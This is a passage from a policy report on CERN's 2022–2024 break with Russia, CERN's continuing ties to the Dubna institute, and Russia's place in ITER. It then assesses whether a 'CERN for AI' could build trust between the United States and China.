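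CERN had excluded a country once before. In 1993 it broke with Serbia and Montenegro to carry out a binding decision of the United Nations Security Council, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025). The Security Council could not order sanctions against Russia, which has a veto there. All 23 CERN members voted for the General Assembly resolution deploring the invasion, but it imposed no sanctions. Russia was the first country that CERN's members chose to exclude without an order from the United Nations.

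### A year of unpublished papers

The war also divided the physicists. A paper from one of the large LHC experiments can have thousands of authors, each listed with an institute. The collaborations could not agree whether to keep naming Russian institutes, so they held back their publications for about a year. In February 2023 they decided to drop the names of Russian and Belarusian institutes and to describe those authors as working for "an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN" (Albrecht et al., *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science*, 2023).

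Two other particle physics experiments, Belle II in Japan and BaBar in the United States, listed every author with a personal identification number instead of an institute. Ali and colleagues prefer this solution because it treats all authors alike. They call the LHC wording discriminatory because it singled people out by their employer's country.

The wording let Russian physicists keep credit for their work while denying recognition to institutes that had backed the war. Although the collaborators had built and run detectors together for twenty years, they needed a year to agree on how to sign a paper. People who argue that shared laboratories build trust assume that goodwill among scientists spreads to their governments, but in this case a conflict between governments caused a dispute among the scientists.

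Some laboratories were stricter. DESY, the German accelerator centre in Hamburg, banned joint publications with Russian institutes and told its staff not to attend conferences where scientists from those institutes would be present.

### Seventeen votes and six abstentions

CERN's council votes in secret, so the best account of its decision to break with Russia comes from The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024), which drew on more than a dozen mostly anonymous sources. In August 2023 CERN's managers gave delegates a confidential fact sheet. It listed 55 Russian and Belarusian scientists as "mission critical" for the LHC and about 100 cases as potential "security problems", a term the sources would not explain. On 6 October the council postponed its decision because it would affect so many people's lives.

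On 15 December 2023, 17 of CERN's 23 member states voted to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus. Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The motion needed a two-thirds majority, or 16 votes, so it passed with one vote to spare, though The Geneva Observer calls the majority overwhelming. The agreements would otherwise have renewed automatically, so abstaining had the same effect as voting to keep them, and two more abstentions would have defeated the motion.

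The abstentions give some support to the idea that scientific ties influence governments. Seven of the 23 states were also members or associates of JINR, at least on paper: Bulgaria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania, Serbia and Slovakia. Four of these seven abstained, compared with two of the other sixteen. But Hungary, Serbia and Slovakia had governments that were friendlier to Moscow than most in Europe, which could explain both their links with JINR and their votes. Italy's abstention is better evidence, because its government firmly supported Ukraine. *Potemkin village of Russian science* (Hryn'ova, 2024) reports that Italy had 49 institutes on JINR's list of partners, more than any country except Russia and the United States. France, however, voted to end the agreement despite its old ties with Serpukhov.

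The Geneva Observer's sources describe influence running mainly from politicians to scientists, whereas Herwig Schopper sees trust passing from scientists to politicians. An ambassador said that "the real discussions happened at the government and ministry levels", and a prominent European scientist complained that delegates had not listened to the physicists' arguments. John Ellis, a theorist who worked at CERN for 38 years, believed that the British line had come from the very top of the government. These sources leaned towards keeping the tie with Russia, but Physics Today found mixed opinion among CERN's researchers, so the governments did not overrule a united profession.

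CERN's cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November. CERN stressed that Russians and Belarusians who worked for institutes elsewhere could continue working with it. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024).

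### What the break cost

The number of people who stood to lose their place fell long before the agreement expired. CERN gave late figures to the French agency AFP, whose report appeared in Dawn (2024), a Pakistani newspaper, and to a Swiss agency for blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024). Together with the earlier counts, they give this sequence:

| Date | Scientists | Who is in the count | Source |
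|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2022 | about 1,000 | Russian institutes, including several hundred people from JINR | Physics Today |
| August 2023 | about 850 | Russians and Belarusians | The Geneva Observer |
| December 2023 | about 500 | Russians and Belarusians | The Geneva Observer |
| September 2024 | fewer than 500 | Russian institutes, without JINR | Dawn |
| 29 November 2024 | fewer than 350 | Russian institutes | blue News |

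Fewer than 650 people left. The first figure includes JINR's staff, who kept their access, and the last apparently does not. Some of the others had found new employers. Most of those still on the list in November 2024 did not live near Geneva, and analysed data from home or came for short stays.

The break was hardest on Russian scientists who had settled near CERN, because they would lose their visas along with their link to the laboratory. Colleagues spent more than two years helping them find posts elsewhere, and about 90 found one in Europe or the United States. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research, told Physics Today that a few dozen could not or did not want to go back to Russia. Some had signed statements against their government, which made returning dangerous. CERN gave priority to them and to people it needed to run the accelerator or the experiments.

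This effort is good evidence of trust and loyalty between scientists. The institutes that hired the 90 paid their salaries and risked political trouble for colleagues whose country was at war with a state that the institutes' own governments supported. They did this while those governments were cutting ties. CERN staff had similarly campaigned for Yuri Orlov without changing the council's policy.

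About 100 doctoral students had to leave. CERN let them use its data for another year to finish their theses and said it might extend that period. Scientists who returned to Russian institutes stayed on the author lists for a year, like anyone else who leaves an experiment.

CERN lost little money relative to its 2023 budget of 1.3 billion Swiss francs. Russia had paid 2.3 million francs a year, about 4.5 per cent of the running costs of the LHC experiments. It had also promised equipment for an upgrade of the accelerator and its detectors, which Mnich valued at 50 million francs and AFP reported as worth 40 million. CERN's spokesman expected no delay to the upgrade. Mnich thought that others had taken over most of the Russians' tasks, but said "there may be exceptions where science will suffer".

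### The dispute over leaving

The CERN Council argued that Russia's aggression went against the laboratory's founding ideals. Physicists who opposed the break formed the Science4Peace Forum in spring 2022 and argued that excluding scientists violated the same ideals. In a petition that May, they wrote that sanctions on scientists put no pressure on the Russian government and often hurt colleagues who had risked their welfare by condemning the war. Hundreds of Russian physicists who worked with CERN had signed an open letter against the invasion.

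Ali and colleagues, writing for the initiative, also argue that states put money and careers into a shared machine because they trust others to keep their agreements. Russian physicists had helped to build the LHC's detectors and then lost access to the data. Ali and colleagues ask whether countries in Asia, Africa or South America will still invest in a project that others may exclude them from. Boris Vannikov raised the same doubt about CERN in 1955.

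The argument has force, but Russia had signed an agreement knowing that either side could end it every five years, and CERN let it run until it expired. A state that wants a firmer guarantee can ask for a different contract. There is also little sign so far that others have drawn the lesson Ali and colleagues feared, since scientists from more than 100 countries still worked with CERN at the end of 2024.

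Ukrainian physicists answered that continued cooperation helped the Russian state. A scientist in Kyiv told the magazine Science that unless CERN broke with Russian institutions, every crime of the Russian government would be "seen as legitimate". Hryn'ova, who was born in Ukraine and works on the LHC's ATLAS experiment for the French research agency CNRS, told Physics Today that the issue was whether to cooperate with institutes that supported the war and did military work. Her objection is to what the institutes do, so it applies whatever their physicists privately think.

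Gerson Sher's support for a boycott of JINR carries particular weight because he spent half a century promoting American cooperation with Soviet and then Russian scientists. He told Physics Today that the present conflict is "a hot war," not a cold one, but he still believes in such cooperation as a tool of diplomacy and expects it to resume after the war.

Sher's distinction does not quite fit CERN's history. The laboratory continued its exchanges with the Soviet Union while Soviet troops fought in Afghanistan, which was also a hot war. But Afghanistan had no link with CERN, whereas Ukraine had been an associate member since 2016 and had scientists in many of the experiments. Ukraine's neighbours in the council also feared for their security. CERN's members seem to have reacted more strongly to the war in Ukraine because it was in Europe and the victim was one of their partners.

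### Why Dubna kept its agreement

JINR's separate agreement with CERN would also renew automatically unless the council gave notice. In June 2022 the delegates recognised JINR as an intergovernmental organisation but noted its "close ties" to the Russian government, which provided most of its funding. They promised to review the agreement in good time, according to CERN's resolution on JINR (2022).

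The council voted twice in 2024 on whether to end its agreement with JINR. In March the motion fell short of the required two-thirds, and T-invariant's sources considered Germany's abstention decisive. In June, 13 of the 23 states voted to end the agreement, three fewer than needed, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN*, a republished T-invariant article. At least four governments that had voted to break with Russia therefore did not vote to break with JINR. Many states abstained, and only Hungary clearly opposed the break, Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reported. László Lengyel, a Hungarian delegate, said his country simply wanted to continue a research collaboration that worked well.

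The main argument for keeping ties with JINR was legal. Like CERN, JINR belongs to several governments. One scientist told The Geneva Observer that JINR was no more Russia than CERN was Switzerland. CERN had an interest in this principle, since it would not want others to treat it as part of its host state.

Both sides lobbied hard before the June vote. Borys Grynyov, who represents Ukraine at CERN and had represented it at JINR for most of the time since 1997, told The Times that the Dubna agreement gave Russian spies a back door to advanced science. On 13 June President Vladimir Putin visited Dubna and declared Russia open to cooperation. Hryn'ova sent colleagues at CERN an email quoting from Putin's meeting there as evidence that JINR served Russia's military industry. The visit probably did not reassure delegates who doubted JINR's independence.

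The renewed agreement runs until January 2030 under tight limits. Gianotti (2024) confirmed in *News from the June 2024 CERN Council Session* that the restrictions of March 2022 remained in force. JINR is still suspended as an observer, the two laboratories may not start new joint projects, and only scientists who were already involved may take part. The joint summer schools have also stopped. Sasha Glazov, a physicist at DESY who grew up in Dubna, told *Physics Today* that one of these schools had inspired him as a student.

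Some Russian physicists had hoped to return to CERN by taking posts at JINR. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reported that CERN would close this route. Mikhail Kovalchuk, a Russian official close to Putin, also opposed it. He heads the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre that now includes the old Serpukhov laboratory. According to Meduza, he forbade his staff to seek posts at JINR for this purpose and called the return of Russian specialists from CERN "a gift".

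Relations between CERN and JINR appear to be more than symbolic, although Swissinfo reported that CERN's spokesman described them that way. In November 2025, 244 people from JINR, including family members, had access to CERN's site, and another 80 could use its computers. Physics World's *Joint Institute for Nuclear Research 'deeply embedded' in Russia's military efforts* gave a similar total of 321 in 2026.

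### The case against Dubna

In her 2026 paper, Hryn'ova disputes that JINR is international in any important sense. In 2023, Russia paid more than 80 per cent of the institute's budget of nearly $200 million, and 93 per cent of its staff of about 5,000 were Russian citizens. The Soviet Union paid only 47 per cent of the budget in 1956, so by this measure the institute has become less international.

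Her second argument is about JINR's neighbours. Raduga, a bureau that designs cruise missiles, including the Kh-101, is across the Volga from the institute. A Kh-101 hit a children's hospital in Kyiv on 8 July 2024, less than three weeks after the council's vote. JINR helped found Dubna's university, and JINR scientists teach there. In 2009 about 30 per cent of the university's graduates went to JINR and 10 per cent to Raduga. JINR and Raduga have also planned housing together to attract young specialists.

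Hryn'ova also found that governments had sanctioned at least 80 of JINR's 212 Russian partner organisations. Ukraine had sanctioned 71 of these, the United States 35 and the European Union 20, with many on more than one list. The finding is serious, but Ukraine, as the country under attack, has reason to draw its list widely. The European Union, to which most CERN members belong, had sanctioned fewer than one in ten of the partners.

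Most of her facts come from JINR's own research plans, its brochures and a history of Dubna by the town's former mayor, so others can check them. They show that JINR trains people for arms makers and shares facilities with them, but they include no case of knowledge from CERN going into a weapon. The closest is a 2014 JINR report about electronics that its staff had tested both in a CERN beam and at Raduga, where a military representative supervised. The electronics were for a scientific instrument, so the report is evidence of shared facilities but not of transferred secrets. When Physics World asked about the paper, JINR's spokesman said that nobody in the administration could comment.

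As with China's physicists at Dubna, the risk is that people take home what they learn, in this case how to build fast, reliable detectors. If delegates saw this as a danger, an agreement that admitted no newcomers was a reasonable compromise, because it limited how many more people could learn to build them.

### Who left Dubna and who came closer

JINR lost members soon after the invasion. The Czech president signed his country's withdrawal in August 2022, according to *Czech Republic withdraws from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research* (vyzkumne-infrastruktury.cz, 2022). *Czech-Russian nuclear research terminated after over 60 years* (Radio Prague International) reported that the country asked all 25 of its experts at Dubna to leave. Poland also left. Ukraine's government approved its own withdrawal on 2 September, and the science ministry said that Ukrainian scientists condemned JINR's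 passivity about the war, according to *Ukraine withdraws from JINR headquartered in Russia* (Ukrinform, 2022).

Some physicists regretted these decisions. Richard Lednický, a Czech physicist who had worked with Dubna, told Research Professional News that withdrawal would "harm Czech science a lot" and hardly affect JINR. Ivan Wilhelm, a Czech member of JINR's scientific council, supported leaving, although he expected some projects to stop.

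JINR's membership fell from 19 states in 2022 to 15 by early 2026, after Moldova also left. Two of the 15, North Korea and Slovakia, are suspended. Hryn'ova counted Bulgaria and Romania as suspended in 2024 but as active in 2026, although JINR still warned in its research plan for 2026 that they might limit cooperation. Ukraine sanctioned JINR on 8 August 2025.

Other countries have moved closer to JINR. Brazil, China and India have become partners, a status below membership, which for China is a partial return to an institute it left in 1965. JINR's director, Grigory Trubnikov, made his first official visit to Serbia to discuss what the Government of Serbia called new directions of strategic cooperation. Grynyov protested against JINR's role in the field's main international conference, held in Brazil in July 2026. JINR was a leading sponsor and had a representative on the organising committee,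 according to ZN.UA (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

JINR has therefore kept an international membership partly by replacing countries that oppose Russia's war with countries that do not. It may still be useful for science, but it is less useful than before as a place for rivals to meet, because most of the governments that see Russia as a threat have left or limited their participation.

### Why Russia is still in ITER

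Russia remains a full member of ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The project aims to heat hydrogen until its nuclei fuse and release energy, while magnets hold the hot gas away from the walls. Euronews' *The Russian exception* (September 2026) reported that Russia still had a role despite European sanctions and that the European Union relied on Russian expertise and technology.

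The European Union pays the largest share of ITER, and most of its members had voted to end Russia's part in CERN, so greater trust in Moscow cannot explain why Russia stayed in ITER. The agreements behind the two projects were very different. Seven members (China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) signed ITER's founding treaty in 2006, and it has no procedure for expelling one of them. Any member except the European Union, which is the host, may leave, but it still owes its share of the construction costs.

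The members also depend on one another for parts, because they contribute mostly by building components, and the reactor cannot work unless all the main ones arrive and fit. Russia made one of the six large ring-shaped magnets that control the position of the hot gas, which is about nine metres across. The magnet left St Petersburg by ship in November 2022, nine months into the war, and reached the site the following February. Ordering a replacement elsewhere would have taken years.

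CERN needed Russia much less by then. The LHC had been running for over a decade, and the two-year wait before the final vote gave the experiments time to train replacements for the 55 critical people. Russia also no longer had a machine that CERN wanted to use, as it did in 1967. A physicist involved in launching NICA, Dubna's new collider, told T-invariant that it covers energies physicists had already studied at older machines in the United States and at CERN.

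### What decided which ties survived

The three ties show how little the outcome depended on friendship between scientists:

| Tie | Contract | Decision | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and CERN | Five-year agreement that either side could end | 17 votes to end it, 16 needed | Ended 30 November 2024 |
| JINR and CERN | Five-year agreement that either side could end | 13 votes to end it, 16 needed | Continues to January 2030 without newcomers |
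| Russia and ITER | Treaty without a procedure for expulsion | No comparable vote | Russia still a full member |

Physicists from JINR and from other Russian institutes had worked on the same detectors with the same colleagues, and those colleagues had no obvious reason to trust one group more than the other. The JINR group stayed because its employer had a different legal status and because four votes changed. At ITER, the treaty and the need for Russian parts kept the collaboration going despite hostility between the governments. Ali and colleagues also mention the International Space Station, which has relied heavily on Russian engines to stay in orbit and on American solar panels for power.

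Because ITER's members depend on one another, the Europeans cannot easily exclude Russia even if they come to believe they should. Defenders of such projects seldom mention this drawback. A state that fears a rival may therefore avoid this kind of project, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when physicists proposed a single world accelerator.

Neither the surviving ties nor the break with CERN has visibly affected the war. ITER's council regularly brings Russian officials together with European and American ones, but there is no sign that they have used it to discuss Ukraine. Turkey and the United Nations arranged the July 2022 agreement between Russia and Ukraine that let grain ships leave the Black Sea. The break with CERN ended Russia's access to a laboratory with no military purpose, and a leading adviser to Russia's president welcomed the loss.

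Each side also warned that the other's policy would strengthen the Russian military. Hryn'ova fears that JINR's staff will take skills home from CERN, while Glazov fears that young physicists without access to CERN will turn to weapons work. Both fears are plausible, and nobody has published figures that would settle the matter. In 2024, a JINR physicist told T-invariant that dozens of acquaintances had left for Germany and the United States and that many others had gone into information technology.

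Schopper expects old scientific ties to help on the "day after" a war, and Sher is confident that cooperation will resume when this one ends. But a senior physicist on the ATLAS experiment told T-invariant that the damage would take several generations to repair. The 90 Russians who found posts in the West and the group from JINR could help restart cooperation. CERN admits nobody new from Dubna, however, so fewer people on the two sides know each other each year. A Dubna student who was 22 when the invasion began, and not yet registered at CERN, will be almost 30 when the agreement next expires.

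## Whether a CERN for AI would build trust

Most proposals for a CERN for AI would keep rivals out, so they could not build trust between hostile states even if they succeeded. They would pool money, computers and researchers among countries that already get on well. Only a few proposals would bring the United States and China into one organisation.

### Proposals with and without China

The most detailed plan is a European one, *Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations. It takes up a call by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The founders would be countries in the European Union and the European Economic Area, joined by partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Only "trusted allies" could become full members, with votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would do less sensitive work. One reason for these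 limits is "preventing sensitive technology transfer to geopolitical competitors".

The blueprint uses the word "trust" often, but nearly always about AI systems that a hospital or a manufacturer can rely on. It suggests that admitting partners from outside the Union could help in "building mutual confidence", but those partners would already be trusted. This is the closest it comes to arguing that a shared laboratory builds trust between rivals. The project is meant to make Europe more competitive. *CERN for AI*, the think tank's first report on the idea, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, is subtitled "The EU's seat at the table".

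Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a much wider membership in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. He hopes that every country will eventually join a single civilian project. Its members would first design secure chips and data centres together, then pool their research on AI safety, and only then build systems well beyond human intelligence and share the benefits. The United States would lead from the start, with its closest intelligence allies and countries that matter to chipmaking, such as Japan and the Netherlands. Brundage calls the question of China "critical" and thinks the project cannot postpone it for long.

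Brundage accepts that there is little or no trust between Washington and Beijing, and he does not expect friendships among researchers to create it. He suggests small matched steps instead. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second would do the same, and the first would then go to 3 per cent. Members could also sign promises that bind them only once enough others have signed. Each round would give members some evidence that the others keep their word, which is a more direct way to build trust between governments than friendship between scientists. SESAME raised money in a similar way when Iran, Israel and Jordan made matching pledges, though Iran never paid.

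Chatham House considers a narrower institution that would do only safety research. It presents CERN as a model of science "in the service of discovery and peace" and argues that CERN's founding convention insulates it from political pressure. But it treats the suspension of Russia's observer status in 2022 as a useful safeguard against individual states' actions. These points are hard to reconcile, because a laboratory is not insulated from politics if its council can suspend a partner over a war. Chatham House sees the "new cold war" between the United States and China as an obstacle to the proposed AI laboratory, and does not suggest that the laboratory would ease it.

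The aim of a CERN for AI in these plans is safety, scale or independence from American companies. None of them relies on Herwig Schopper's idea that confidence passes from scientists to politicians. Anyone who also wants a CERN for AI to build trust has to show that AI meets the conditions that allowed rivals to share physics laboratories.

### Military use

CERN's planners chose an accelerator because nuclear energy was too sensitive to share. Advanced AI is more like nuclear energy in this respect because it has military uses. In November 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, added that America's technological lead was the best defence against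 "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Brundage defines his project as civilian but calls military use "one of the hardest parts". He considers allowing members to develop defensive military systems inside it, which would make it quite unlike CERN.

Restricting the laboratory to safety research would help, but less than one might expect. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that some safety techniques also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answers those people prefer. This makes the model less likely to give harmful answers, but also more useful for almost any purpose, including military ones.

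### What each side needs from the other

At Serpukhov the Soviet Union had the largest accelerator and CERN had the instruments to use it. The resources of the United States and China in AI are less complementary. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. American researchers would therefore gain little from access to a Chinese machine.

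China could use American chips, but Washington limits what it can buy. The best chip available under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. AsiaOne reported Bessent as saying that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China tried to build its own chips. Because China is trying to end its dependence on American hardware, it is unlikely to join a laboratory that would renew it.

Cost is also a weaker reason to share than it was in physics. CFG estimates that the European laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025. The largest American companies can pay for their own machines, whereas no European country in the early 1950s was willing to pay for its own.

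The United States and China need each other's researchers. Bucknall and colleagues report that Americans and Chinese collaborate on research more than people from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Each government also needs information that only the other can supply, such as whether one of the other's new models has behaved dangerously. Neither can get this information by spending more at home, so it is probably the best basis for a bargain.

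### A host that could admit everyone

SESAME's founders chose Jordan partly because scientists from every member could enter the country. A CERN for AI could find a similar host for its staff, but permission to use its computers might depend on Washington. Since 19 November 2026, data centres with advanced chips have needed an American licence if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except to certain American-owned users. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said it wanted to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls.

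Switzerland is not one of the five newly listed countries, and the rule on remote access concerns companies, so an intergovernmental laboratory there with Chinese academics might not be covered. But few hosts would build an expensive machine on that assumption without asking Washington first. The United States refused to license a laser for CERN's work at Serpukhov, even though CERN was on neutral soil.

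A host could turn to Chinese chips and models, but it might then need Beijing's consent. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Chinese researchers could therefore give foreign colleagues remote access to a restricted model more easily than they could install it in Geneva.

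### Publication and skills

CERN publishes its results, which reassures governments that no member is gaining a secret advantage. An AI laboratory could also publish a good deal, since American export law generally exempts published research and China's draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. But Brundage, who wants the project to be as open as possible, would still keep secret its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. He would also experiment with dividing knowledge of the methods among teams so that no single leaker could reveal everything, but he recognises that too much division might prevent outsiders from trusting the project.

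Even if a laboratory published everything, its staff would take home skills, as the Chinese physicists who had worked at Dubna did. A similar transfer has happened in AI. Microsoft set up a research institute in China in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the institute introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Bucknall and colleagues treat the institute as an investment that strengthened the whole field. American companies could also use the published design, so this kind of transfer can benefit both countries.

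The two governments have become less willing to accept such transfers since then. Bucknall and colleagues warn that safeguards that seem sufficient while a field looks harmless may fail once governments see it as a national security matter, as happened with nuclear research. The November rule also tightened controls on chip design and manufacture. CFG lists scientists taking new techniques back to their home institutions as an advantage of its laboratory. This is probably an advantage among allies, but American controls aim to prevent much the same thing when the home institution is in China.

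### What rivals could study together

These obstacles are much smaller for some kinds of research than for others. Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research against four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety: the work may advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Suitable for rivals? |
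|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Partners learn about hardware and its weaknesses, or build in a way to cheat | More suitable |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Each side pushes for rules that favour it | More suitable |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster | A partner tampers with it or uses it for something harmful | Less suitable |
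| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Partners learn secrets, or ways to draw out dangerous abilities | Less suitable |

Verification works well because it can often be limited to checking facts a developer has already declared. An inspector confirming how much computing power was used in training does not need to learn how the model works. The Open Skies Treaty similarly limited military observation flights by allowing countries to photograph each other's territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

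Evaluations are riskier to share because a good test can also show how to improve a model. Researchers found that language models did much better on many tasks when told to "think step by step", and developers later built this instruction into some of their products. A rival who learned a similar trick for testing dangerous abilities could use it to strengthen those abilities. The risk is lower for other tests, such as those that check whether a model gives false or biased answers.

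This assessment is a problem for a CERN for AI because the shared cluster, the part most like CERN, is in one of the less suitable areas. Bucknall and colleagues compare the cluster with CERN and the International Space Station and expect it to build "mutual trust in the computational infrastructure". But a researcher could trust the cluster to run an experiment correctly without trusting a government that helped pay for it.

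Their ratings are reasoned judgements that nobody has tested in a working exchange. None of the 22 authors lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution, and Chinese officials might rate the areas differently. For instance, they could regard inspections of data centres as especially risky because these would reveal how far behind China's hardware is.

### An invented exchange on the Serpukhov model

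Suppose the United States and China made a bargain like the one at Serpukhov to work on verification. They want a way to check how much computing power a data centre has used to train a model, without seeing the model itself. They might later need it to enforce a limit on very large training runs. Twenty researchers from each country work near Geneva for five years, under a committee of six scientists from each side, as at Serpukhov.

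The Americans bring 512 H200 chips and the Chinese bring a cluster of Huawei chips with similar total power. Each side needs the other because the method has to work on both kinds of hardware. Some researchers train small models on public data and try to cheat, for example by hiding part of a training run, while others try to catch them.

| | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Brings | H200 chips and software that records their use | Huawei chips and engineers who know their faults |
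| May need permission for | Giving Chinese companies access to the chips; sharing unpublished technical details | Exporting cluster technology; installing a restricted model abroad |
| Know-how that could leak | How American companies manage and protect large clusters | How well Huawei's chips perform and where they fail |

According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Chinese exporters of the listed technologies already have to register in advance, although the controls are still in draft. The Chinese team could avoid part of the problem by using only published models.

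The cluster would be too small to help either country build a leading model. One H200 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, 512 of them would perform about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The largest models of 2025 took hundreds of times as many to train. The hardware itself would also reveal little, since Chinese companies can already buy the H200 under licence.

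The most sensitive knowledge would be in the researchers' heads. Someone who has spent five years detecting hidden training runs would know how to hide one. A partner could also build a secret flaw into the method and use it later to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders who find flaws. This would reduce the danger but also show other countries how the checks work.

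The exchange could end if Washington withdrew the licences, if either side accused a researcher of spying, or if a crisis over Taiwan made travel impossible. It could also end quietly if Huawei's newer chips made the equipment in Geneva obsolete, much as Serpukhov lost its main attraction when Fermilab reached a higher energy. A five-year contract would let either government leave without much embarrassment, whereas a treaty like ITER's would be harder to leave and therefore harder to get signed.

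If it succeeded, the researchers would have to rely on each other's measurements, and some would probably become friends. The governments would benefit only if the committee reported to officials who were negotiating about AI. Even then, the main benefit would be a method that works when the two sides do not trust each other.

### Inspectors or colleagues

Some people would therefore start with inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have called for something similar for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists a joint project for safety research separately from a body that would set standards and possibly monitor whether countries keep to them. On this view, a laboratory is at best a useful extra, because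 a government does not need to like a rival whose conduct it can check.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, proposed an inspection agency alongside a CERN for AI, a single facility that would train the most advanced models. Only countries that accepted verifiable limits could import large numbers of chips. This would give the inspectors a real sanction, but it would be strongest against countries that depend on imports. China is trying to make its own chips, and the sanction would weaken if it succeeds.

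The history of nuclear weapons gives reason to doubt both halves of the plan. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled or inspected all dangerous atomic activity, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Brundage concedes that his project might fail in the same way, but he sees two differences that could help. AI began in private companies instead of a military programme, and only a few suppliers can make the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Having so few suppliers makes large projects easier to find, but AI's private origin seems less reassuring now that both governments treat it as a strategic technology.

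Inspection also depends on methods that are not yet fully developed. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues wrote that methods for verifying the use of AI chips were "nascent" and that methods for proving complex AI systems safe were severely underdeveloped. Governments will be slow to accept a method that only their rival designed. The best defence of shared research is that if scientists from both countries develop a method together, each government can ask its own scientists whether it works.

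The earthquake detectors that American and Soviet scientists set up in Kazakhstan in 1986 are good evidence for this reply. But those scientists worked directly on whether a state could cheat, and they did it without a permanent laboratory. The precedent supports joint research on verification much more than it supports a large institution for general AI research.

Governments have also shared safety technology without working together. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets, and that both countries gained from preventing an accident. A method that reliably stopped AI systems from copying themselves without permission might also be suitable to share this way, without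 building a laboratory.

### Scientists' meetings and official talks

Senior Chinese and Western scientists already have a place to discuss such methods, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have been held since 2023 and end with joint statements. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, participants named verification as a possible subject for cooperation. Like the Pugwash conferences, the dialogues deal directly with the danger that worries governments, and some participants advise officials. They require far less money and trust than a laboratory. Bucknall and colleagues speak well of them, but one of those colleagues, Yoshua Bengio, has taken part in them, and two others work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises them. No published decision by either government cites the dialogues as its reason, so their influence is still uncertain.

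Official contacts began later than academic ones but have since moved quickly. American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" while China's State Council still calls it AI.

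Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bucknall's group considered testing less suitable for cooperation between rivals, so officials may be willing to go further than cautious researchers expect, or they may intend to share only the least sensitive methods. A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

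Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back. His administration is therefore unlikely to join an international laboratory with authority over American companies, though it might still accept a small bilateral exchange.

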